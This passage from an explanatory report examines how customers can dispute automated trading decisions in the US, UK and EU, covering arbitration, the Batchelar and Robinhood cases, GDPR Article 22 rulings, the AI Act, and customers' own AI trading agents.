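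Most importantly, neither statement mentions how the broker makes money, even though Cielak's case for the proposal rests on brokers' incentive to encourage trading. Shapley values wouldn't necessarily reveal that incentive, because they divide a score among a model's inputs. If a firm trained its model to find the prompts most likely to produce a trade, that goal would shape every score without appearing as a factor. Margaret would learn more about the conflict of interest from being told plainly that the broker earns more when she trades than from all 14 percentages.

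Cielak also recognises that firms could split an awkward factor into smaller pieces to keep it off the list. In the second statement, debt is the only factor that counts against Nvidia, at −12%. If the firm split it into three factors of −4% each, all three could drop out of the top seven, and Margaret would see only reasons to buy. Cielak would require standard definitions to prevent this.

A factor's effect can also depend on the customer. An interest in technology news might make a prompt more likely for someone with few technology shares and less likely for someone who already owns several. Cielak suggests separate tables for different types of customer, and a time stamp on each explanation because firms may retrain their models every day. These measures would make the statements more accurate, but also longer and harder to read, and few investors read disclosures in full as it is.

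Cielak answers that some insight is better than none. The FCA's experiment can't refute this because everyone in it received an explanation, but it shows that adding accurate information can make people's judgements worse. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on these prompts that would have made firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest instead of disclosing them, partly because it thought more information might not reduce the prompts' harmful effects. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

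The statements might be more useful to regulators than to Margaret. A regulator could collect thousands of them and check whether an app targets people who tend to trade impulsively, which no customer could tell from her own alerts. The regulator would also need to know what the firm had trained the model to achieve.

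## What happens when a customer disputes an automated trade?

A customer who spots an error first has to try to persuade the firm to correct it. If the firm refuses, she can usually take the dispute to an arbitrator in the US or an ombudsman in the UK. Neither expects her to be a programmer, but in the US she has to build the case herself, while in the UK the ombudsman's staff investigate it.

### Complaints in the US and the UK

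| | US: broker, then FINRA arbitration | UK: firm, then Financial Ombudsman Service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm's deadline for answering | No fixed deadline | Eight weeks for most complaints |
| Customer's deadline for going further | Six years after the event | Six months after the firm's final response, and within six years of the event or, if later, three years of when she should have known she could complain |
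| Cost to the customer | A filing fee that rises with the size of the claim, possible hearing fees and any lawyer | Free |
| Who can demand documents | Either side can ask the other for them, and the arbitrators can order the other side to comply | The ombudsman can require them from the firm |
| Effect of the decision | Binds both sides, with very few grounds for going to court | Binds the firm if the customer accepts it |

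Most US brokerage contracts require customers to take disputes to arbitration, where one or three arbitrators decide the case instead of a court. A customer can also report her broker to FINRA or the SEC, but these regulators don't act on her behalf and may do nothing about her loss.

The six-year US time limit runs from the event, even if the customer discovers the fault much later. Betterment reduced its scans in January 2016, and the SEC's order came more than seven years later. If a customer learned of a similar fault at a FINRA broker from such an order, she would be too late to claim for its first year. The UK's alternative limit of three years from when she should have known about the fault would help her.

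For US claims of up to $50,000, a single arbitrator normally decides on the documents alone unless the customer asks for a hearing. These paper cases took an average of 5.2 months in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 16.4 months for cases with a regular hearing, according to FINRA's *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics*. Arbitrators awarded damages in 58 of the 238 customer cases they decided in that period, or 24%. They did so in 29% of cases with a regular hearing and 18% of paper cases. Customers with lawyers or stronger cases may be more likely to ask for a hearing, so the gap doesn't prove that a hearing improves a customer's chances.

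Arbitrators decided a fifth of the customer cases that closed. About 69% of customer cases typically end in a settlement, and the customer receives some money in the vast majority of those, according to FINRA's *Resolution and Results for Customers*. Settlement terms are usually private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss a typical settlement covers.

It is also impossible to say how often customers win disputes about software. FINRA's list of the 15 most common types of dispute includes negligence (1,015 cases in the first nine months of 2026) and unauthorised trading (155), but has no category for automated decisions. A complaint about a faulty router could fall under several headings. Arbitrators don't have to give reasons unless both sides ask for them in advance, so a customer can learn little from earlier cases.

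FINRA's Discovery Guide lists the documents that each side should normally hand over in cases with a hearing, such as account records and correspondence. The lists don't apply automatically in cases decided on paper. They suit disputes about what a human broker said or recommended. A customer who wants source code or test results has to make a separate request, and the broker can object.

Technical records may become harder for customers to obtain. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-06* (2026) opened a consultation on modernising arbitration. It asks about limits or stricter standards for document requests that go beyond the guide, according to the law firm Bressler's *FINRA Seeks Feedback on Modernizing Its Arbitration Forum*. Such limits would save money in ordinary disputes but would seriously disadvantage customers who need technical records.

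A customer who wins may still not be paid. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, said in a statement carried by Mondo Visione that 37 cents of every dollar awarded to customers in 2024 went unpaid. The risk is probably much lower with a large online broker than with a small firm that may close.

In the UK, an investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service collects evidence from both sides, so the customer doesn't have to know which records to request, though she can also use data protection law to ask for her own data. The investigator then suggests an outcome, and either side can ask an ombudsman for a final decision. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, considering among other things the law, the regulator's rules and good industry practice, so a firm can still lose when the contract favours it.

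This is a much better arrangement for someone with a $160 loss. But the service resolves individual complaints and doesn't routinely test firms' software, so it could miss a fault that shows up only across many accounts. Its overall success rate is weak evidence about trading complaints because most of its cases concern products such as car finance, credit cards and current accounts.

### How software decides to close a customer's positions

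Automatic liquidation produces some of the largest disputes, because the software can sell a customer's holdings within minutes and without asking her. Suppose a customer has $100,000 of shares and owes her broker $70,000, so her own stake is $30,000. If the broker requires a stake of at least 25% of the shares' value, she needs $25,000 and meets the requirement. If the shares fall to $92,000, her stake drops to $22,000, which is $1,000 less than the $23,000 she now needs.

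The software can fix this by selling $4,000 of shares and using the money to repay part of the loan. She then has $88,000 of shares and owes $66,000, so her stake is exactly 25%.

A bad price on that sale can increase the shortfall. If the software got only $2,500 for the $4,000 of shares, she would still owe $67,500. Her stake would be $20,500 against a requirement of $22,000, so the shortfall would have grown to $1,500. The software would then have to sell more, perhaps at another bad price.

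Software therefore needs a way to choose trades that reduce the shortfall without costing too much. The settlement in *Batchelar v. Interactive Brokers* refers to one way to compare trades, which is to divide the improvement in the customer's margin position by the cost of the trade. If closing a position improves her margin position by $3,000 and costs $500, the ratio is six. If the price worsens before the trade goes through, raising the cost to $1,500, the ratio falls to two.

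### Batchelar v. Interactive Brokers

Robert Scott Batchelar, an online trader from Massachusetts, had sold securities short through Interactive Brokers, meaning he had borrowed them to sell and would have to buy them back later. When his account no longer met the margin requirement, Interactive Brokers' software began buying them back for him.

The software made 51 trades in just over 20 minutes, at prices from $5.00 to $83.40 a unit, according to FinanceFeeds' *Ex-customer accuses Interactive Brokers of inappropriate attempt to forum shop*. Eight of the trades took place within 19 seconds, at prices from $7.00 to $83.40. Batchelar said the software had paid far more than the market price and cost him between $95,145 and $113,807.

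He sued in December 2015 on behalf of himself and other customers. FINRA arbitration doesn't accept class actions, so the case went to federal court.

Batchelar first claimed breach of contract. His agreement let the broker liquidate his positions "in its sole discretion", at any time, in any manner and without notice. In *Batchelar v. Interactive Brokers, LLC* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Connecticut dismissed the claim because the contract didn't require the software to reduce his shortfall or to get him a good price. The judge also cited the public interest in letting brokers protect themselves when customers' accounts can't cover their loans.

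His other main claim was negligence, which required him to show that the defendants owed him a duty of care, that they breached it and that the breach caused his loss. The judge dismissed this claim too. She thought the negligence claim against the broker merely repeated the contract claim. She also found that alleging a "programming error" in the software wasn't enough, because his complaint didn't identify the error or explain how it had hurt him.

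Batchelar needed the code to describe the error precisely, but he couldn't demand the code until he had described the error well enough to avoid dismissal. His amended complaint instead described how the software had traded at prices far from those other people were getting at the same time, and in September 2018 the appeal court accepted that this could suggest negligence. The court upheld the dismissal of the contract claim but told the lower court to reconsider the negligence claim, according to the ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Batchelar v. Interactive Brokers, LLC*.

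A year later, in *Batchelar v. Interactive Brokers, LLC* (2019), a different judge let the negligence claim go ahead. He concluded that Connecticut law would recognise a duty of care in designing and using the liquidation software. This was the case's most important ruling for other customers, because it meant that a broker with the right to liquidate an account could still be liable for doing so with carelessly designed software. The defendants then asked him to put the question to Connecticut's supreme court. The district court refused in 2020, so the supreme court has not said whether he was right.

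The broker also filed a counterclaim against Batchelar for about $75,000, according to FX News Group's *Interactive Brokers seeks to collect $75k from client suing it for negligence*. It argued that he had agreed to keep enough money in his account at all times. A customer whose account ends up in debt after a liquidation risks a similar counterclaim if she sues.

Batchelar spent years getting evidence from the broker. The court ordered the broker to hand over the source code, but in August 2020 Batchelar complained that three of its six modules were missing. His experts said they needed the missing code to confirm their opinions and to find instructions that had affected every customer in the class. FinanceFeeds' *Court says Interactive Brokers to produce missing source code info* reports that the court told the broker to produce it. Batchelar's lawyers also questioned seven witnesses under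 oath, including senior engineers, before the court let them question the broker's chairman in July 2025.

By then, his argument had become much more specific. He alleged that the software let trades go through on worse terms than it had authorised, according to FX News Group's *Interactive Brokers fails to secure protective order for Thomas Peterffy*. This is easier to test than whether a price was reasonable, because an expert can compare what the program approved with what it did. But the expert needs the code and trading records to do this.

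In January 2026, the two sides asked the court to approve a $5 million settlement, according to Law360's *Batchelar v. Interactive Brokers, LLC et al*. It covers US customers whose accounts the software liquidated between December 2013 and July 2025 with at least one trade at a ratio above zero but below three. The broker identified them from its own records. Claim Depot's *Interactive Brokers $5M Securities Class Action Settlement* says that they don't need to file a claim, that some may also have debts to the broker cancelled, and that the court scheduled a hearing for 17 June 2026 on whether the settlement is fair.

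The defendants denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the software was faulty.

Batchelar's lawyers asked for about $1.65 million in fees and $1.63 million in expenses from the settlement, according to *Firms Seek $1.65M Fee In Interactive Brokers Settlement* (Lotshaw, 2026). Those payments, plus up to $100,000 for Batchelar, would leave about $1.6 million in cash for customers before administrative costs. Lotshaw puts the settlement's total value at $6.8 million, presumably because that figure includes the cancelled debts.

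The expenses alone were at least 14 times the loss Batchelar claimed, so a case like this is realistic only if many customers share the cost.

### Cancelling a "clearly erroneous" trade

US exchanges have a much faster procedure for trades at plainly wrong prices. An exchange can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price is far enough from a reference price, usually that of the last trade before it. The basic thresholds for shares are:

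| Reference price | 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Outside those hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

If XYZ had last traded at $10, a customer buying at midday would have to pay at least $11 a share to reach the threshold. If she paid $10.90 a share for 25 shares, she would have overpaid by $22.50 but would have no remedy under the procedure.

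Exchanges cancel few trades made during normal hours. A separate system blocks trades outside price bands that move with the market, and exchanges generally don't review trades made within the bands. The cancellation procedure matters most when the bands aren't operating or fail, and outside normal hours, when they don't apply.

Only a member of the exchange can request a review, normally within 30 minutes of the trade. Retail customers aren't members, so within that time a customer has to notice that the price looks wrong, reach someone at her broker and persuade the firm to make the request. Exchange officials can also start a review, which is more likely when a fault affects many people.

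Many retail orders never reach an exchange because a wholesaler fills them. FINRA can cancel those trades, but its officials review them on their own initiative, so even the customer's broker can't start a review by formally requesting one.

Cancelling a trade can also hurt customers. Suppose a customer buys 25 shares at $8 during a sudden fall and sells them at $10 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she has sold shares she doesn't own and must buy 25 more, perhaps at $11. The strict deadline and wide thresholds protect people who have already acted on a trade.

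The cancellation rules also leave many bad trades in place. When an event affects at least 20 stocks, the price error needed to cancel a trade rises to 30%. After Knight's router malfunctioned in 2012, exchanges cancelled trades in six of the 154 stocks involved. A customer who overpaid by 15% because of Knight's orders had to keep her shares at that price.

### The night Blue Ocean cancelled everything

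On 5 August 2024, a wave of sell orders overwhelmed the system of Blue Ocean, a US venue for trading shares overnight. That day, Blue Ocean cancelled trades whether or not their prices were wrong. Its overnight session falls during the day in South Korea, where 19 brokers used the venue to offer customers US shares.

Blue Ocean cancelled every trade made between 1:45 and 3:06 a.m. New York time, according to Asia Economy's *US Weekly Transaction Cancellations Spread*. One market participant told Markets Media that cancelling them was easy because the venue didn't report overnight trades until the next morning.

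In Korea, the cancelled trades were worth 630 billion won (about $435 million) across roughly 90,000 accounts, an average of 7 million won ($4,800) per account. These figures are the value of the trades, not the customers' losses. For example, a customer whose $4,800 sale was cancelled got her shares back, and she lost $500 if they were worth only $4,300 by the time she could sell them again. Brokers took different amounts of time to restore accounts, so customers with the same cancelled trade could have lost very different amounts.

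Nobody accepted responsibility for those losses. Korean brokers relied on a clause in their standard terms that excuses them when events such as war or natural disasters prevent trading, according to Asia Economy's *630 Billion Won in Canceled Trades*. An overloaded computer doesn't fit easily in that category, since a venue can plan for heavy traffic. But the computer belonged to Blue Ocean, which said US rules didn't make it liable.

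Korea's Financial Supervisory Service calculated the size of the cancellations and encouraged brokers and customers to settle voluntarily, according to Asia Economy's *US Stock Weekly Trading Cancellation Amount 630 Billion KRW*. Six months later, customers still had no compensation agreement, The Korea Times' *Blue Ocean CEO apologizes to Korean investors, vows to rebuild trust* (2025) reports.

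By then Blue Ocean had replaced its system with one it said could handle a thousand times as many messages, and its chief executive promised never to cancel trades again. It also introduced a policy that would pay up to $250,000 a month in compensation for future problems. In an incident on the same scale, the full amount would come to less than $3 per account. Eighteen Korean brokers later resumed daytime trading, according to The Korea Times' *Blue Ocean says it is 'fully prepared'*.

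### FINRA's 2021 settlement with Robinhood

A regulator can do much more. In June 2021, Robinhood settled with FINRA, agreeing to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in compensation, plus interest, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed.

Part of the case was about outages. Robinhood's app and website went down on 2 and 3 March 2020, so customers couldn't place orders while share prices were moving sharply. Some lost tens of thousands of dollars. FINRA found that Robinhood had failed to supervise the technology it relied on. More than $5 million of the compensation was for customers affected by outages.

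FINRA also found that Robinhood had given customers false or misleading information about how much cash they had, how much they could spend and whether they could trade with borrowed money. Some customers who had switched off margin borrowing could still end up owing money through certain options trades. Others saw incorrect negative balances.

One customer who had switched off margin and seen an inaccurate negative balance died by suicide in June 2020. According to FINRA, he hadn't understood how his account could have used borrowed money. The settlement made findings about what Robinhood told its customers, but not about the cause of his death.

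A customer with an alarming balance needs to reach someone who can check it quickly. At the time, Robinhood handled most customer support by email and offered little help by phone. An ordinary complaint procedure may take weeks, which is too slow when an error needs urgent correction.

Robinhood also used software to decide which customers could trade options. FINRA found that these "approval bots" had accepted thousands of people who didn't qualify or whose answers made little sense, including some under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience. Approved customers had no obvious reason to complain, because they had got what they asked for.

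Robinhood had also failed to report tens of thousands of written complaints to FINRA between 2018 and 2020. Hundreds of complaints about wrong balances would have suggested a fault, even though any one of them could be a misunderstanding. Individual customers couldn't see such a pattern, and the missing reports made it harder for FINRA to see it.

Customers also brought a class action over the March 2020 outages. Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Gets Final OK for $9.9 Million Settlement Over Outages* (2023) says that it covered nearly 146,000 accounts and that the customers estimated their losses at $20.4 million. That is an average of about $140 per account, and the settlement came to about $68 per account before any deductions for legal costs.

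### What decided these disputes

Contract terms did the most to protect the firms. They defeated Batchelar's contract claim, and Korean brokers used them to refuse compensation. Robinhood stopped customers from buying certain popular shares in January 2021, and the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, later held that the customers' contract allowed the restriction. It also held that Robinhood had no duty in negligence to avoid causing purely financial losses. Batchelar's negligence claim survived under Connecticut law, but a similar claim might fail elsewhere.

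Customers relied on their own records early in a dispute but later needed the firm's too. Batchelar's amended complaint succeeded because anyone could compare the prices of his trades with the market. If the broker's software had instead failed to make a trade, as Betterment's did, he would have had no suspicious price to show the court. Once the case was under way, he also needed the broker's code.

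Deadlines matter most when a customer wants to reverse a trade rather than get compensation. Batchelar's case lasted a decade, but a request to cancel a clearly erroneous trade normally has to arrive within half an hour. A broker that takes a day to answer complaints will miss that deadline.

A regulator can avoid most of these obstacles. It can demand records, and it isn't bound by the customer's contract, which can't excuse a firm from following the rules. In April 2020, when oil futures fell below zero, Interactive Brokers' system couldn't accept negative prices, which affected hundreds of customer accounts. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, found that the broker had known negative prices were possible but hadn't adequately prepared for them. Its order included compensation, and the customers didn't have to sue.

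Regulators choose which cases to pursue, though, and they need authority over the firm that caused the problem. Korea's regulator could put pressure on the 19 local brokers, but the system that failed on 5 August 2024 belonged to a company in the United States.

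## When does the law entitle a customer to an explanation or a human review?

Batchelar had to sue his broker to learn how its software had chosen his trades. A customer in the EU may not have to, because data protection law gives people rights against some decisions that software makes about them, including a right to an explanation. It is uncertain whether those rights cover trading. The EU's highest court has interpreted them in two disputes about credit scores, so a customer using them against a broker has to argue by analogy.

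### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that has a legal effect on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

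In practice, Article 22 is a ban, although it is worded as a right, so a firm can break it even if nobody objects. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA.

Despite the ban, a firm may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the customer give her side, contest the decision and have a human at the firm intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards, and the court interprets these as including the same rights.

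Article 22 doesn't set a deadline for the review or require the firm to compensate the customer for a mistake. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision.

### SCHUFA and the firm that only supplies the score

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts and gives lenders the resulting scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and erase what she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

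The CJEU rejected that argument. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because lenders relied on the score so heavily, calculating it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation, since it hadn't decided anything. The lender couldn't have given her one either, since it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

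A trading app that buys fraud scores from a supplier could create the same gap. If the app nearly always blocked accounts with bad scores, the supplier might owe a blocked customer an explanation, even though she had never dealt with the supplier.

The law is less clear when the software and the person who approves its decisions belong to the same firm. The court looked at how strongly the lender relied on the score, but didn't say how much thought an employee must give a recommendation before the decision no longer counts as automated. Its reasoning does make it risky for a firm to rely on token approval by an employee to avoid Article 22.

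### What a sufficient explanation contains

The second dispute began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment had found that she couldn't afford it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU had to decide what explanation the agency owed her.

The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her also suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal impossible to understand. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed much more:

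- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The CJEU chose a simpler standard. The agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. The system's complexity didn't excuse the agency from explaining. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

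That would be a counterfactual, so a firm could meet the legal standard with an explanation that gives customers little help in disputing a past decision.

The words "actually applied" are more promising for customers. An explanation that repeated Betterment's outdated claim of daily scans would fail the court's test, because it would describe a procedure the firm no longer used. But the customer would still struggle to discover that the explanation was false, since the ruling doesn't guarantee her the formula or the comparison scores that the expert wanted her to have.

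### Trade secrets

The agency also argued that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. The CJEU held that a firm must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interests against the firm's and decides how much she may see. An Austrian law normally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, courts can't apply that law, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

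This procedure suits trading software well. An EU customer couldn't count on receiving the kind of source code that Batchelar's experts needed, but an official could examine it for her without the broker having to show it to her or to a rival. However, an authority that mostly handles marketing emails and data leaks may lack the expertise to judge liquidation software.

### Applying the test to four trading decisions

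The two rulings establish the conditions, hold that a credit score can meet them, and specify what the firm must then explain. Neither ruling deals with a trade, so the answers in the table are arguments from the text of Article 22, and some are much stronger than others.

| Decision | Does Article 22 apply? | Best reason | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic liquidation | Probably | The sale ends the customer's ownership of her shares | The software may only be doing arithmetic on her account, without evaluating her |
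| Blocked account | Probably, if software alone keeps it blocked for more than a short time | She can't sell her shares or withdraw her money | Staff may have reviewed the block |
| Rebalanced portfolio | Usually not | Most rebalancing trades change little | A large sale could leave her with a large tax bill |
| Order routing | Almost certainly not | A bad route usually costs her cents | Small losses add up if she trades often |

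**Automatic liquidation.** Article 22 of the GDPR may apply to automatic liquidation, although a broker could point out that its margin formula is the same for everyone. The GDPR's preamble describes such decisions as "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and comparing a loan with the value of some shares may not sound like that. But Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that a decision can qualify without any profiling. The GDPR also lists a person's economic situation among the things that profiling evaluates, and what a customer owes compared with what she owns is part of that.

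The broker's better defence is the contract exception. Prices can fall faster than staff can review accounts, so letting software sell may be necessary to protect the loan. This is harder to argue when the account is only slightly short of margin and the market is calm, because waiting an hour would cost the broker little. Even if the exception applied, the customer would keep her right to a human review, and a clause giving the broker "sole discretion" over liquidations shouldn't remove it.

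The review would normally come after the broker had sold the customer's shares. The broker could explain that its software wouldn't have sold them if she had paid in enough cash to cover the shortfall. This might satisfy the court, but it wouldn't explain why she got a bad price. The court defined the explanation mainly as an account of how the firm used her personal data, so it is unclear whether a broker must also explain how it traded.

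For customers whose accounts are blocked, the closest ruling is a 2023 case about Uber drivers. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 of the GDPR to Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, because Uber could show little more than symbolic human involvement. Losing access to one's savings for weeks could be as serious as losing access to work, but a lock that ends after a five-minute identity check probably wouldn't be serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

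The customer may still not get much explanation. The GDPR's preamble allows automated decisions that the law authorises to prevent fraud, and money-laundering rules can forbid a firm from telling a customer that it has reported her. In that situation, a human review would help her more than an explanation, because a reviewer can see the evidence even if she can't.

If shares have grown from 60% to 63% of a $50,000 portfolio, rebalancing software sells $1,500 of them and buys something else. This trade is hardly comparable to being refused a loan, and the customer hired the service to make it. The more important decision probably came earlier, when software used her answers about her income and attitude to risk to set a target mix of investments. That was profiling, and it could affect her savings for decades. A customer who wants a human review would do better to request a review of the target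 mix than of a single trade.

**Order routing.** If the XYZ customer's broker sent her order to a firm that charged a cent a share too much, she lost 25 cents. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the decision affected her, so a loss that small almost certainly falls outside it, even if millions of other customers lost the same amount.

EU investment law requires a firm to show a client, if she asks, that it executed her order in line with its own policy. The firm doesn't have to show that no other way of executing the order would have been better.

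In all four cases she can also ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include the records of her own orders. The CJEU treats this right as separate from the right to an explanation, so it doesn't depend on Article 22. For a customer who suspects that the software used a wrong balance, the data may be more useful than a description of the software's logic.

### Has the EU changed Article 22?

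The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a package of changes to digital rules known as the Digital Omnibus, but the EU had not amended the article by early December 2026. The proposal would have let firms rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A broker would have found it easier to defend an automatic sale, because the customer could no longer argue that the broker's staff had plenty of time to decide. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

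The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have rejected the proposed changes to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council text that appeared to remove them. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions no change to the rules on automated decisions. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), so the proposal could still return.

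The Council wants to let firms treat some requests for personal data as excessive. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the example of a person who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the firm receiving them. The Council's wording should not affect a customer who asks once for the records of a disputed sale.

### Why the AI Act adds little for investors

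The EU's AI Act looks as though it should fill some of these gaps. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to have effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can do, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The Act also requires firms to make overseers aware of automation bias.

Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear explanation when a firm bases a decision about her on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a firm couldn't avoid it by adding a human approver. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already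 provide such a right.

Neither article helps much with trading, because algorithmic trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes software that assesses whether people can repay credit, and uses in areas such as hiring and policing. It mainly covers AI that could shut people out of jobs or essential services, and the EU already had separate rules to keep trading algorithms from disrupting markets. This reasonably explains why a wholesale dealer's pricing model was left out, but it is less convincing for software that sells a retail customer's holdings, since market rules do little to protect her from a bad decision about her own account.

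An AI system that assesses whether a brokerage customer can repay a margin loan could therefore be high-risk, while the system that later sells shares from her account to repay the loan isn't.

The list could change, since the EU reviews it every year, according to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the law firm Macfarlanes' guide to ESMA's 2026 briefing. Even if trading were added, Article 14 wouldn't require a human to approve each trade, as Glah (2026) points out in *The AI Act is coming for your trading system*. Glah, who founded a trading-software company, reads Article 14 as requiring oversight that works in practice, including a kill switch that staff can use.

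The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

### The UK after the 2025 Act

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR. These came into force on 5 February 2026.

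A UK firm may now generally let software make significant decisions about people without having to show that a contract requires it or that the person explicitly consented. But the firm must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

The change may make little difference to automatic liquidation, because brokers could already argue that their contracts made it necessary. It matters more where that argument was weak, for example if an app used a customer's behaviour to restrict what she could trade. Before the change, she could have argued that the firm had no right to automate the decision at all. Now she would usually have to accept the automation and ask for a review.

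The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". This makes it harder for a firm to rely on an employee who clicks "approve" without looking, but it leaves open how closely the employee must look. The UK's data protection regulator has long held that a token human gesture isn't enough. It promised new guidance after the Act passed, but whether it has issued a final version is unconfirmed.

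UK courts may take the two EU rulings into account but don't have to follow them, because both came after Brexit. A UK customer therefore has a less certain right to an account of the procedure a firm "actually applied". Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, argued for a statutory right to an explanation and reported evidence that the public wants one for refused credit applications. Their argument concerned credit, and the Act that followed did not include an express right to reasons, so a firm could tell a customer that software had sold her shares without saying much about why.

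### Why US borrowers get reasons and investors don't

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives borrowers a right to specific reasons when a lender refuses their application. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this to AI in guidance from September 2023. According to the news site PYMNTS, the agency said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if they use a model too complex for them to understand.

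Under the guidance, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of her spending had to identify the behaviour that counted against her. Citing "purchasing history" wasn't enough. The duty to give reasons is in the statute, so an agency can't remove it by withdrawing its guidance.

An investor has no similar federal right when software trades for her. She can ask where her broker sent her orders, and the broker has to follow rules on how it treats her. But if the broker's software sells her shares, no federal law entitles her to the specific reasons it chose those shares at that moment.

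The difference is partly historical. Congress passed the credit law to stop discrimination, and a lender that has to give reasons will find it harder to hide a refusal based on sex or race. Margin software that looks only at balances and prices doesn't raise that concern in the same way. But reasons also let people correct mistakes, and that argument applies just as well to investors, who can lose shares because of a wrong balance as easily as borrowers can be refused a loan because of a wrong debt record.

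### The SEC's abandoned proposal

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a different approach for investors, a rule on predictive data analytics that would have covered most technology that brokers and investment advisers use to predict or steer what investors do. A firm would have had to check whether the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise the conflict, not just disclose it.

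The best argument for the proposal was that investors can't see this kind of conflict. An alert that persuaded 20,000 customers to buy 25 shares of XYZ each would earn a broker about $1,200 at the rate market makers pay Robinhood, or six cents a customer. Nobody would complain about six cents, but a customer who bought a bad investment because of the alert could lose far more. Software can also test thousands of alerts and keep the ones that produce the most trades, even if no employee intends to exploit anyone. Existing duties mainly cover recommendations, and firms can argue that an alert isn't one.

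Opponents, including two of the SEC's five commissioners, thought the proposal covered far too much. Its definition of technology could have included even an ordinary spreadsheet used to compare investments. Brokers already had to act in their customers' best interests when making recommendations, and advisers had a broader duty of loyalty. Opponents also feared that firms would drop helpful tools, such as reminders to diversify, to avoid the cost of proving them free of conflicts.

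The objection to the definition was good, but it didn't refute the case for a narrower rule, such as one that stopped brokers from training a model to choose prompts by how much trading they generate. The SEC didn't pursue one. In June 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the proposal along with 13 others and said that any future rule would require a new proposal.

Even if the SEC had adopted the proposal, customers wouldn't have gained a right to an explanation or a human review. It would have required firms to run checks and keep records of them for SEC examiners to inspect. That could have helped customers who never suspected that an alert served the broker's interests, but a customer disputing a particular trade would still have had to build her own case.

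## What changes when customers use their own trading agents?

Batchelar could point out that the software that closed his positions belonged to his broker. That argument is harder for a customer who uses an AI trading agent, because she picks the agent, tells it what to do and decides whether to check its orders. Robinhood's published terms also make her responsible for any losses.

A customer who uses her own trading agent also has to supervise it. Trading firms split the testing, limit-setting and monitoring among several people, but she does all of it herself, and the agent often trades while she is at work or asleep.

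### How Robinhood's agents work

In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to its trading platform. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI system operate other companies' services. The customer types an instruction in plain English, and the agent carries it out using Robinhood's tools. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for looking up share prices, checking available money, simulating an order to see any warnings, placing an order and cancelling one.

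If a customer asks an agent to buy 25 shares of XYZ, the agent might look up the price, simulate the order and then place it. Robinhood's router still has to choose a market maker, so the agent adds another automated decision to the existing ones.

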